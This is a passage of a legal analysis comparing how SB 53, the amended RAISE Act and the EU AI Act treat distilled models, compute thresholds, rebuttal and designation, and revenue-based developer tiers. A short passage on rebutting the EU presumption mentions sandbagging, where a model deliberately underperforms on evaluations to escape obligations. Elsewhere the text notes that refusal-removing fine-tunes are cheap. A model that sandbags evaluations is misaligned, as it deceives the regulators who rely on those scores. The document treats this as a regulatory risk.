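The amended RAISE Act has the same wording and gap. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether this brings them within the law. Governor Hochul's approval memo for the original act, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified to describe the limits of its knowledge. That provision makes sense only if the modified model can still be a frontier model.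 The amended act's section on incident reports omits this provision and requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models". A developer could argue that a model fine-tuned by an unaffiliated third party is no longer one of its models.

### The distillation clause that New York deleted

The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, as originally introduced in March 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, or if a developer produced it by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model. The distilled model did not have to meet any minimum compute or cost of its own.

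The bill defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples of the right answer. Each part of the definition left a way out:

- A student as large as its teacher was not a "smaller" model, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers.
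- A developer could use the teacher to score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning, and argue that this was not supervised learning.
- The bill had no test for "similar" capabilities. A developer could point to a ten-point gap on a science benchmark, like the one DeepSeek reported, and say that its student was not similar enough.
- The clause covered only students of a model that met the compute and cost tests itself. If a developer distilled the student again, the second student was outside the definition.

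By the time the governor signed the act in December 2025, the legislature had added a minimum compute cost for distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a distilled model only if that cost exceeded $5 million. Skadden's client summary, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), describes the clause the same way. The bill had included the $5 million figure from the start, but as part of the test for which companies were large developers.

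The signed version also changed how developers calculated the cost. The original bill counted all the compute used in training, at average market prices for cloud computing. The signed version counted only the "final training run", at average published prices. Using published prices could have widened the clause slightly, because they are often higher than the prices large customers negotiate. Counting only the final run narrowed it, probably by much more, because this excluded earlier runs and arguably the cost of generating data with the teacher model.

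The chapter amendment that brought the act close to California's removed the distillation clause. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and the governor signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals and replaces the original article. The new definition of "frontier model" does not mention distillation and instead includes California's sentence about a preceding foundation model. Cooley also lists the distillation provision among those the amendment removed.

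The broad reading of "material modifications" is harder to defend in New York than in California because New York's legislature removed a clause that covered distillation by name. A court would need a good reason to conclude that the more general phrase, copied from another state, also covers distillation.

### The EU's one-third rule

In the EU, the treatment of a derived model depends largely on who makes it. Under the European Commission's rule, a provider's later work on its own model doesn't create a new model at any point in the lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that this includes work after release. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider must therefore also keep assessing the risks of the versions it fine-tunes or quantizes.

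The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, which suggests that a provider's own distilled variant belongs to its teacher's lifecycle. But the Commission says a lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, which builds a model's general capabilities. A student model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens has had its own such run, so a provider could plausibly call it a separate model. The student would then have to meet the compute threshold on its own, and the guidelines say a developer need not count the teacher's training compute.

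A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, and because it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models.

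For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A company could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify such a model and still fall below the threshold, although that is nine times the amount that would create a presumption of systemic risk for a model trained from scratch. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

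If the company cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a parent with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company modifying the 3 × 10^26 model therefore faces a threshold 30 times lower if it doesn't know how much compute the original took, which makes ignorance a poor way to avoid duties.

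A company that passes the test need only document its modification and the new data, and have a copyright policy for that data. But if the parent was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

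The Commission's other reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This division of responsibility is sensible for a customer-service chatbot but works less well for a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals. Removing refusals can take very little compute and may change the risk considerably. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the company that did the fine-tuning as a provider, but it would have to depart from its own test.

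### One student under the three laws

Training a teacher model with 10^12 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If its student has 3 × 10^10 parameters and is trained from scratch on 10^13 tokens, the student's training takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.6% of the teacher's compute.

| Law | The teacher's developer trains the student | Another company trains the student |
|---|---|---|
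| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not a frontier model on the narrow reading; a frontier model on the broad one | Probably not a frontier model, and the company is not a frontier developer on this training alone |
| RAISE bill as introduced | Frontier model, if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's | The same, but the company has duties only if it is a large developer |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Frontier model only if its final run also cost over $5 million | The same, with duties only for a large developer |
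| EU AI Act, under the guidelines | Part of the teacher's lifecycle, or a separate general-purpose model | A separate general-purpose model |

Whether this student met New York's $5 million floor would have depended on the hourly price of chips. With H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the training run takes about a million chip-hours. That costs about $3 million at $3 an hour, which would exempt the model, or $6 million at $6 an hour, which would make it a frontier model.

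In the EU, the student is probably a general-purpose model if it counts as a separate model, because its training used well over 10^23 FLOP. Whether it also reaches the 10^25 threshold depends on where its training data came from, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts. If the teacher generated all 10^13 tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the student's own training would bring the total to about 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold.

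The student exceeds the EU threshold once the teacher generates about two-fifths of its training data. The developer could avoid this by publishing the data, although few companies would want to give it to their competitors. Even if California and New York counted all the compute used to generate the data, the student would still be far below their threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Who would bear the burden

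The case for leaving student models out is that many of those who distil and fine-tune models are small companies or academics. They may not know how much compute training the teacher model took, and a test of "similar" capabilities would require them to compare their model with one they don't control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53's thresholds are meant to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks, while exempting smaller companies and less capable systems.

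That is a good objection to counting a parent's compute for every developer, but a weak one to the clause New York deleted. The signed act placed duties only on companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A start-up with one $6 million student model would have had no duties, and would have needed 17 such models to become a large developer. The clause mainly affected companies that had already trained a frontier model and were distilling it into cheaper products.

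The objection would be stronger if New York restored the clause today, because the amended act places some duties on frontier developers of any size. Lawmakers could avoid that by applying the clause only to large frontier developers.

Without such a clause, a large developer could train a frontier model, keep it in-house and sell only models distilled from it. On the narrow reading of SB 53, the developer would never deploy a frontier model, so it would never have to publish a transparency report on the original or the distilled models. The EU has more room to respond, because the Commission can treat the distilled models as part of the original model's lifecycle, or designate one as a systemic-risk model despite its low compute.

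## The EU's capability test, its rebuttal and the Commission's power to designate

The EU's legal test is based on what a model can do, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A provider can therefore argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California and New York appear to have no equivalent of the rebuttal or the designation power.

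### The legal test

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act contain the test and the procedure, and Annex XIII lists what the European Commission considers when it designates a model. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes as an attempt to simplify the Act, began to apply on 27 July 2026. The Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages show the text as of that date, and neither marks any change to these two articles.

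Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

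According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, training compute was one of the relevant approximations for a model's capability when the Act entered into force. The legislators wanted benchmarks to supplement it and expected some of a model's abilities to become clear only after release.

Like the Seoul commitments, the definition ranks models against each other. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the definition sets no fixed level of capability and that it expects the required level to change as models improve. The guidelines do not say how many models count as "the most advanced" and, like the White House wording, do not explain how to rank a model with uneven abilities. Article 51 calls for evaluation with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission plans to specify these in delegated acts, which can fill in or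 amend details of the law, but it does not seem to have adopted any yet.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested how such a test might work. They were outside experts writing for the Joint Research Centre, and their proposal does not represent the Commission's position. An evaluator would run a model on existing benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming, and combine the results into one number. In simplified form:

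capability score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the model's score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which scores tend to rise and fall together across many models. Earlier research cited by Hobbhahn and colleagues found that three components accounted for 97% of the variation in models' capabilities, so a few numbers can summarize many benchmarks. A model has high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches a threshold based on a reference model that the enforcement authority would choose.

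Suppose, for example, that science has a weight of 0.4 and mathematics and programming 0.3 each, and that the reference model scores 80, 90 and 70. Its capability score is 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 80. A second model scores 76, 94 and 74, which gives it 80.8, so it passes although it is worse at science. If the authority later switches to a new reference model that scores 90, 96 and 84, a total of 90, the second model fails even though it has not changed.

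Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and models every six months. The choice of reference model would probably matter more than any other part of the formula. With GPT-4o, which they used as an illustration, GPT-4.1 would very likely have passed. If the authority instead chose the best model on the market, hardly any other model would pass.

### Notifying the Commission

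A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The guidelines require notice before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and does not notify the Commission. Three months into training, its managers approve another 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The expected total is now 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two-week notification period starts at the approval, even if the actual total stays below the threshold for another month. The company must report its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method.

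As written, Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute its training took. The Commission reads it more narrowly. It explains in two footnotes to its guidelines that, until a delegated act adds other tests, a provider has to notify only if its model crosses the compute threshold, or if the provider has modified a model with high-impact capabilities heavily enough to cross the separate threshold for modifications.

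This narrowing comes from the regulator and has a practical justification. A provider can calculate its compute but has no official way to tell whether its model matches the most advanced ones. However, the Commission won't receive notifications about advanced models that fall below its compute threshold. The Court of Justice could still read Article 52 more broadly.

### Rebutting the presumption

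Along with its notification, a provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. To overturn the presumption, its arguments must be well substantiated and must "manifestly" call it into question.

A provider's most direct argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. This can succeed because the Act ties systemic risks to high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects the provider to submit whatever it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, its kinds of input and output, the tools it is expected to use and its context length (how much text it can process at once).

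The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. A company that today notified a model like Inflection-2, the smallest on Epoch AI's list, might have a good case for rebuttal, because it could show that the model barely exceeded the threshold and was well behind the leading models on benchmarks. The option to rebut is a reasonable answer to the complaint that fixed thresholds cover too many models, at least for companies with the resources to assemble the evidence.

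That evidence can be weak because notice may be due before training starts, so a provider may have to make its case about a model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission accepts forecasts from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from how performance has improved with more compute. But Hobbhahn and colleagues caution that predicting capabilities this way is "still elusive", and a provider that wants an exemption has a reason to choose a forecast of lower capabilities.

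It also has a reason to get low scores once the model is ready. Developers can sandbag, which means deliberately making a model underperform on a test. They can also use the less blatant method of running the model without tools or with little time to think. Hobbhahn and colleagues have proposed countermeasures.

The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. If a developer trains a highly capable model to refuse questions about biological weapons, the Commission still considers the model to pose systemic risks, and counts the refusals only towards the developer's duty to reduce those risks. Without this rule, almost any developer that invested in safety could claim its model wasn't risky.

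It is less clear how a provider could admit that its model has high-impact capabilities and still show that it presents no systemic risks. Article 52 concerns the model's characteristics, so a provider that argued that only a few customers will have access would be relying on a fact about distribution instead.

### While the Commission decides

Submitting arguments does not suspend a provider's duties for systemic-risk models. If the Commission rejects the arguments, those duties have applied since the model first met the capability condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision, but because the duties apply in the meantime, a provider gains nothing on paper from a long procedure.

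Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the Commission's file. The Commission gives reasons for its decision whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

A provider that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially, or if it learns that the information supporting it was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. This gives some protection against pessimistic forecasts, because a company that wins an exemption with low predicted scores and then builds a much better model has to report back.

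This procedure would have suited OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The presumption would probably have applied, and OpenAI could have tried to rebut it by showing that o3 was more capable. But it would have had to send evidence to the Commission, rather than give a journalist a one-line answer, and it would have had to meet the duties in the meantime.

It might also have lost, because the public could not yet use o3 when GPT-4.1 came out, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Since high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced general-purpose models, a provider probably can't show that its model is behind the frontier by comparing it with a stronger one it is still testing.

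### Leaving the category when other models improve

The Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. A company that notifies the Commission in 2027 of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore win an exemption that the Commission would have refused for the same model in 2025.

A provider whose model is already in the category is in a worse position. Article 52 lets it present arguments only with its notification, and the reassessment procedure covers only models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The provider could plausibly argue that a model that no longer matches the leading ones no longer meets the condition in Article 51, but the Act does not provide a procedure for making that argument.

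There is a case for leaving it out, since a model with a dangerous ability does not become safer when a better one appears.

### Designation and Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model in two situations. If a provider failed to notify the Commission as required, the designation confirms a status the model already had, so the duties date from when the model met the capability condition. The Commission can also fine the provider. If the Commission instead decides under Annex XIII that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, the duties begin when it informs the provider.

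The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts with two-year terms, and its remit includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Under *Article 90* of the Act, an alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

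Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list of criteria. The table applies them to a hypothetical model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | The hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Size | Number of parameters | 10^11 |
| (b) Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens | 1.33 × 10^13 tokens |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or a combination of estimates such as cost, time and energy | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
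| (d) Modalities | Kinds of input and output | Text and images in, text out |
| (e) Capabilities | Benchmarks and evaluations, autonomy, scalability, access to tools | Matches the leading models; can write and run code |
| (f) Reach | Impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | 14,000 business users in the EU |
| (g) End users | Number of registered end users | 2 million |

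The first three criteria concern what went into the model. The Commission can assess these criteria with incomplete information, since it can estimate compute from cost or energy use if it doesn't have a FLOP count. Modalities matter because a score that is impressive for a video model may be ordinary for a text model. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output, so a language model that can also design proteins might attract the Commission's attention. The Commission could not designate a model that handles only proteins, because its power covers only general-purpose models.

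Criterion (e) is closest to the legal test. It covers how many tasks a model can do without further training and how well it can learn new ones. It also covers what a model can do with tools and without supervision, which compute does not measure directly.

The annex does not weight the criteria or require a model to meet a minimum number of them, and the preamble calls for an overall assessment. This makes designation hard for companies to predict. It is also hard to avoid, because keeping one figure below a limit doesn't protect them.

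Only the criterion on reach includes a number. The presumption applies when a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, according to the annex's wording as quoted by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies. "Made available" seems to include businesses that have an account but never use the model.

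The number may still understate how many people use the model. Röttger and colleagues point out that one API customer may run an application with many users of its own. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may have no registered users.

### Can the Commission designate a model for its reach alone?

Röttger and colleagues argue that the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account. The preamble says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market because of its reach. Article 51 also refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact".

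A provider of a popular but unremarkable model would have a good argument against designation. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a model without such capabilities arguably can't pose one. The Commission relies on the same definition when it lets providers rebut the presumption by showing that their models are weak, so it would be awkward for it to reject the argument when designating a model.

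People also disagree about whether popular models need the extra duties. Röttger and colleagues worry about biases that hardly matter in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already. But they accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, and that a criterion based only on reach could dilute the Act's focus on what some regard as the most serious risks. Some of the duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would also do little to reduce political slant in its answers.

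The Commission would therefore be on firmer ground if it designated a model mainly for its capabilities and used its reach as supporting evidence.

### The hypothetical model

The model in the table is plausible, given how little compute DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 took. Its compute is 80% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. However, the Commission allows a 30% margin for estimates, so the model's true compute might be slightly above the threshold.

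Under the text of Article 51, the model is a systemic-risk model as soon as it matches the most advanced models, without any decision by the Commission. The guidelines confirm that duties begin once a model meets either condition. In practice, the provider could conclude that its model falls just short, and on the Commission's reading of Article 52 it would not have to notify anyone. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the provider had claimed in its launch post that the model was as good as its rivals.

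The Commission would probably designate the model to settle the matter, relying mainly on criterion (e) and also citing the 14,000 business users. The provider could reply that the benchmarks overstate the model's abilities, perhaps because similar questions appeared in the training data, and that the model does much worse on unfamiliar tasks. It could also point to the low figures for size and compute, although these matter little if the Commission has good evidence of what the model can do.

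Suppose the Commission informs the provider of its decision on 1 December 2026. The duties apply immediately. The provider can request a reassessment from 1 June 2027, but only by giving objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and confirms the designation on 1 September 2027, the provider must wait until 1 March 2028 to ask again.

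Progress by other developers could count as a new reason. The provider would then have a way to leave the category that the Act does not expressly offer to providers whose models entered it by crossing the compute threshold. The Commission might still keep the designation because of the model's number of users, which would raise the question of whether that number alone can justify it.

### What has happened so far

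As of early October 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model, that the scientific panel has issued a qualified alert or that a provider has rebutted the presumption. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office first used its new investigatory powers in late August, but only to request information.

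Article 52 requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list seems to have appeared, and the article sets no deadline for the first one. The Commission gives providers a contact address for notifications, but there seems to be no public count of those it has received.

The lack of known rebuttals is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish a provider's arguments or its decision on them. A company could win an exemption without the public learning of it, whereas OpenAI's claim about GPT-4.1 was in the news within a day. A published list would let outsiders notice that a well-known model was missing, though it would not reveal the arguments.

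### Information, staff and willingness to act

The power to designate is useful only if the Commission can identify the right models. Developers usually publish benchmark results when they launch a model, so capability is the easiest criterion to check from outside. Reach is much harder to check. Röttger and colleagues conclude that download counts, search volumes and similar public figures are too loosely related to actual use to measure it. Surveys don't work well either, because people often know that they use ChatGPT but not which model it runs on. Only the companies that offer access to a model have reliable usage numbers.

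The Commission can ask for those numbers. It has also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. These could alert it to a low-compute model without a notification.

Staffing is likely to be a constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff as the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. The Centre for the Governance of AI expects a hundred or more models to be above the threshold by the end of 2028. If the providers of 50 of them tried to rebut the presumption, the Commission would have to assess 50 sets of technical evidence and give reasons each time. A threshold that covers many ordinary models could therefore leave fewer staff to look for unusual ones below it.

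The Commission's willingness to use its powers is harder to judge. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence. At the same time, after the EU announced a fine against Google under a different law, President Trump was accusing it of "robbing" American companies.

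Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, said regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If the Commission follows that advice, it might designate the hypothetical model for its capabilities, but would probably not designate a model that was merely popular.

### The contrast with California and New York

SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no exception for a model that turns out to be weak, and the law does not appear to let any official add a strong model that falls below the threshold. The same seems to be true of New York's law, because S. 8828, which rewrote the RAISE Act, adopted California's definition without adding a rebuttal or a power to designate.

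| General-purpose model | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the leaders | Meets the capability test, but the Commission would probably have to designate it | Not a frontier model |
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far behind | Systemic-risk model unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Not a frontier model |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, matches the leaders | Systemic-risk model; a rebuttal would probably fail | Not a frontier model |
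| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, far behind | Systemic-risk model unless the provider rebuts the presumption, with compute 12 times the threshold counting against it | Frontier model, with no way to contest it |

A developer whose model exceeds the American threshold can't argue for an exemption, and neither state needs a regulator with the staff to compare models. But neither state's definition covers a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP that matches the leading models, even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous.

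The lack of a rebuttal is a smaller problem in California and New York than it would be in the EU, because few weak models are likely to take 10^26 operations to train and small developers have lighter duties in both states.

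## Who counts as a frontier developer

California and New York define the company as well as the model and sort companies into two tiers by revenue, so small developers have lighter duties. The EU has no revenue test, and its duties apply to whoever puts the model on the market, however small the company.

### SB 53's two tiers

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold. In law, a person can be a company. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

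Because the definition includes intent, the law covers a company before its model exists. A company that starts a training run planned at 5 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, so the rules against retaliating against safety staff already apply. But intent is harder to prove than compute. A company could plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and decide later whether to extend it. It would become a frontier developer when it decided to extend the run, unless a court found from its budgets and chip reservations that it had intended to do so from the start.

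A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it retires the model, because the definition has no time limit. Whether it belongs to the upper tier depends on its revenue each year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when deploying a model | Seven basic items | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
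| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Must not mislead about catastrophic risk | Must also not mislead about compliance with its own framework |
| Safety staff who raise concerns | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
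| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The gap between the tiers is wider than the duties suggest, because SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers (last row). A smaller frontier developer that never published its transparency report would break the law but face no fine under SB 53. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue, and the attorney general might bring a case under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

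The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents.

### One laboratory, one fact changed at a time

Suppose a laboratory earned $300 million in revenue in 2026 and in 2027 releases a model it trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't need a safety framework. Under the earlier $100 million revenue threshold, it would have needed one. It still has to publish the basic transparency report, but the report doesn't have to say whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities.

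If the laboratory had a parent company with $10 billion in revenue, it would be a large frontier developer, because its affiliates' revenue counts. An affiliate is anyone who controls the laboratory, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue of the parent's other subsidiaries therefore counts too, whatever their business, so a company can't avoid the upper tier by moving its AI research into a small subsidiary.

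A cloud company that earns $100 billion a year could own 20% of the laboratory, with no seat on its board and no say in how it is run. Unlike a parent, this investor doesn't control the laboratory, so it isn't an affiliate and its revenue doesn't count.

Cases between these two are harder because SB 53 doesn't define control or set an ownership percentage. California's Corporations Code defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, and a court might borrow that definition. Under it, an investor with 35% of the shares, half the board seats and a veto over the budget might be in control. The laboratory would reply that a veto lets an investor block decisions but not make them. A laboratory and its investor could negotiate their deal with this distinction in mind. Control matters mostly for young companies with rich investors, since a company like Google exceeds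 $500 million in revenue on its own.

Suppose instead that the laboratory has no such backer, and its revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in August. Its status does not change that year, because its status in 2027 depends on its 2026 revenue. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer, and SB 53 gives it no grace period to write a framework. If it deploys a new model on 30 December 2027, it must provide only the seven basic items, but if it waits until 2 January 2028, it must also provide summaries of its risk assessments.

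Because the test uses last year's revenue, a company normally knows its status on 1 January and can prove it from its accounts. But this can delay the obligation to publish a framework by up to a year, during which a fast-growing company could earn several billion dollars. An acquisition would probably trigger the obligation sooner. If a large company buys the laboratory in June, the new parent is an affiliate from that day, and it already had the revenue in the preceding year.

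The revenue test works least well for a company that sells nothing. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a company could raise $10 billion, spend it on training and stay in the lower tier indefinitely. It would then not have to give California summaries of the risks from using its models internally, even if it used them only internally.

This fits poorly with the law's stated aims. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a laboratory with a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model may well be at the frontier. SB 53 also describes the upper tier as meant for "well-resourced" developers. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the laboratory's training run would take about 280 million chip-hours and cost roughly $840 million at $3 an hour. A company with that much to spend could also afford to hire someone to write a safety framework. Simplicity is a better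 argument for a revenue test, since accountants already calculate revenue and often have to certify it.

SB 53 adds together affiliates' revenue but not their compute, which leaves another gap. One subsidiary in a group could pre-train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another could add 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither subsidiary would have used enough on its own to be a frontier developer. A court might find that the parent initiated the whole training run, especially since the act says courts should construe it liberally. New York's law addresses this more directly by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

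### What New York kept and what it dropped

That phrase was already in the RAISE bill when lawmakers introduced it in March 2025. Lawmakers have since dropped much of the rest of what the bill said about companies. The table compares the New York State Senate's texts of the original bill and S. 8828, the amendment that replaced the act after the governor asked for changes.

| Provision | RAISE bill as introduced | Amended RAISE Act |
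|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on compute to train frontier models, including a model that cost over $5 million | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates |
| Before training begins | A company whose plans would take it past the spending test had to publish a safety protocol first | No equivalent |
| Sale of all rights in a model | The buyer became the large developer | A large developer must renew its disclosure statement |
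| Corporate structures designed to avoid liability | Courts had to disregard them in some cases | No equivalent |
| Groups acting in concert | Count as one person | Count as one person |
| Universities | Accredited ones exempt for academic research | Accredited ones in New York State exempt for academic research |

The new test matches California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a law firm's commentary, says that replacing the compute-based test narrowed the group of companies with the fuller set of duties. The laboratory in the example, whose model used about $840 million of compute, would have been a large developer under the original bill regardless of its revenue. Even if newer chips had cut that cost by three-quarters, it would still have been well over $100 million.

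The change also widens the law's coverage, and this effect will grow. Distilled models aside, the original bill counted a model as a frontier model only if its compute cost more than $100 million. At the prices above, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million, but if chip time fell below about $1.80 an hour, the original bill would no longer have covered a model just over the compute threshold. The amended act has no minimum cost, so it will still cover that model if a company like Google trains it.

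The loss of the clause on selling a model is more straightforward. Under the original bill, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the buyer took over the legal responsibilities. A seller that kept any of the rights stayed responsible, so someone always had the duties. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes the same clause in the version the legislature sent to the governor.

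Without it, a buyer that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer in either state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* says the same of companies that only use, license or host models that others developed. The seller would probably have to publish a transparency report when it sold the model, since the sale makes the model available to a third party. After that, the seller could argue that the model was no longer one of "its" models, and the buyer could argue that it was not a developer. If the model then caused a serious incident, perhaps neither would have to report it. Buying the whole laboratory would avoid this, because the laboratory would still be a frontier developer and the buyer's revenue would count.

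New York's regulator should at least learn of some sales. Before a large frontier developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which would help the office judge who controls whom. But only large developers must file, so a laboratory that considers itself too small to qualify because its main investor lacks control doesn't have to disclose its shareholders.

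The deleted clause on corporate formalities required courts to ignore the separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably built a structure to limit or avoid liability. The structure also had to be likely to frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or to block an injunction. The clause survived the bill's first revision, which is also in the New York State Senate's records, but it is absent from S. 8828, and SB 53 has no similar clause.

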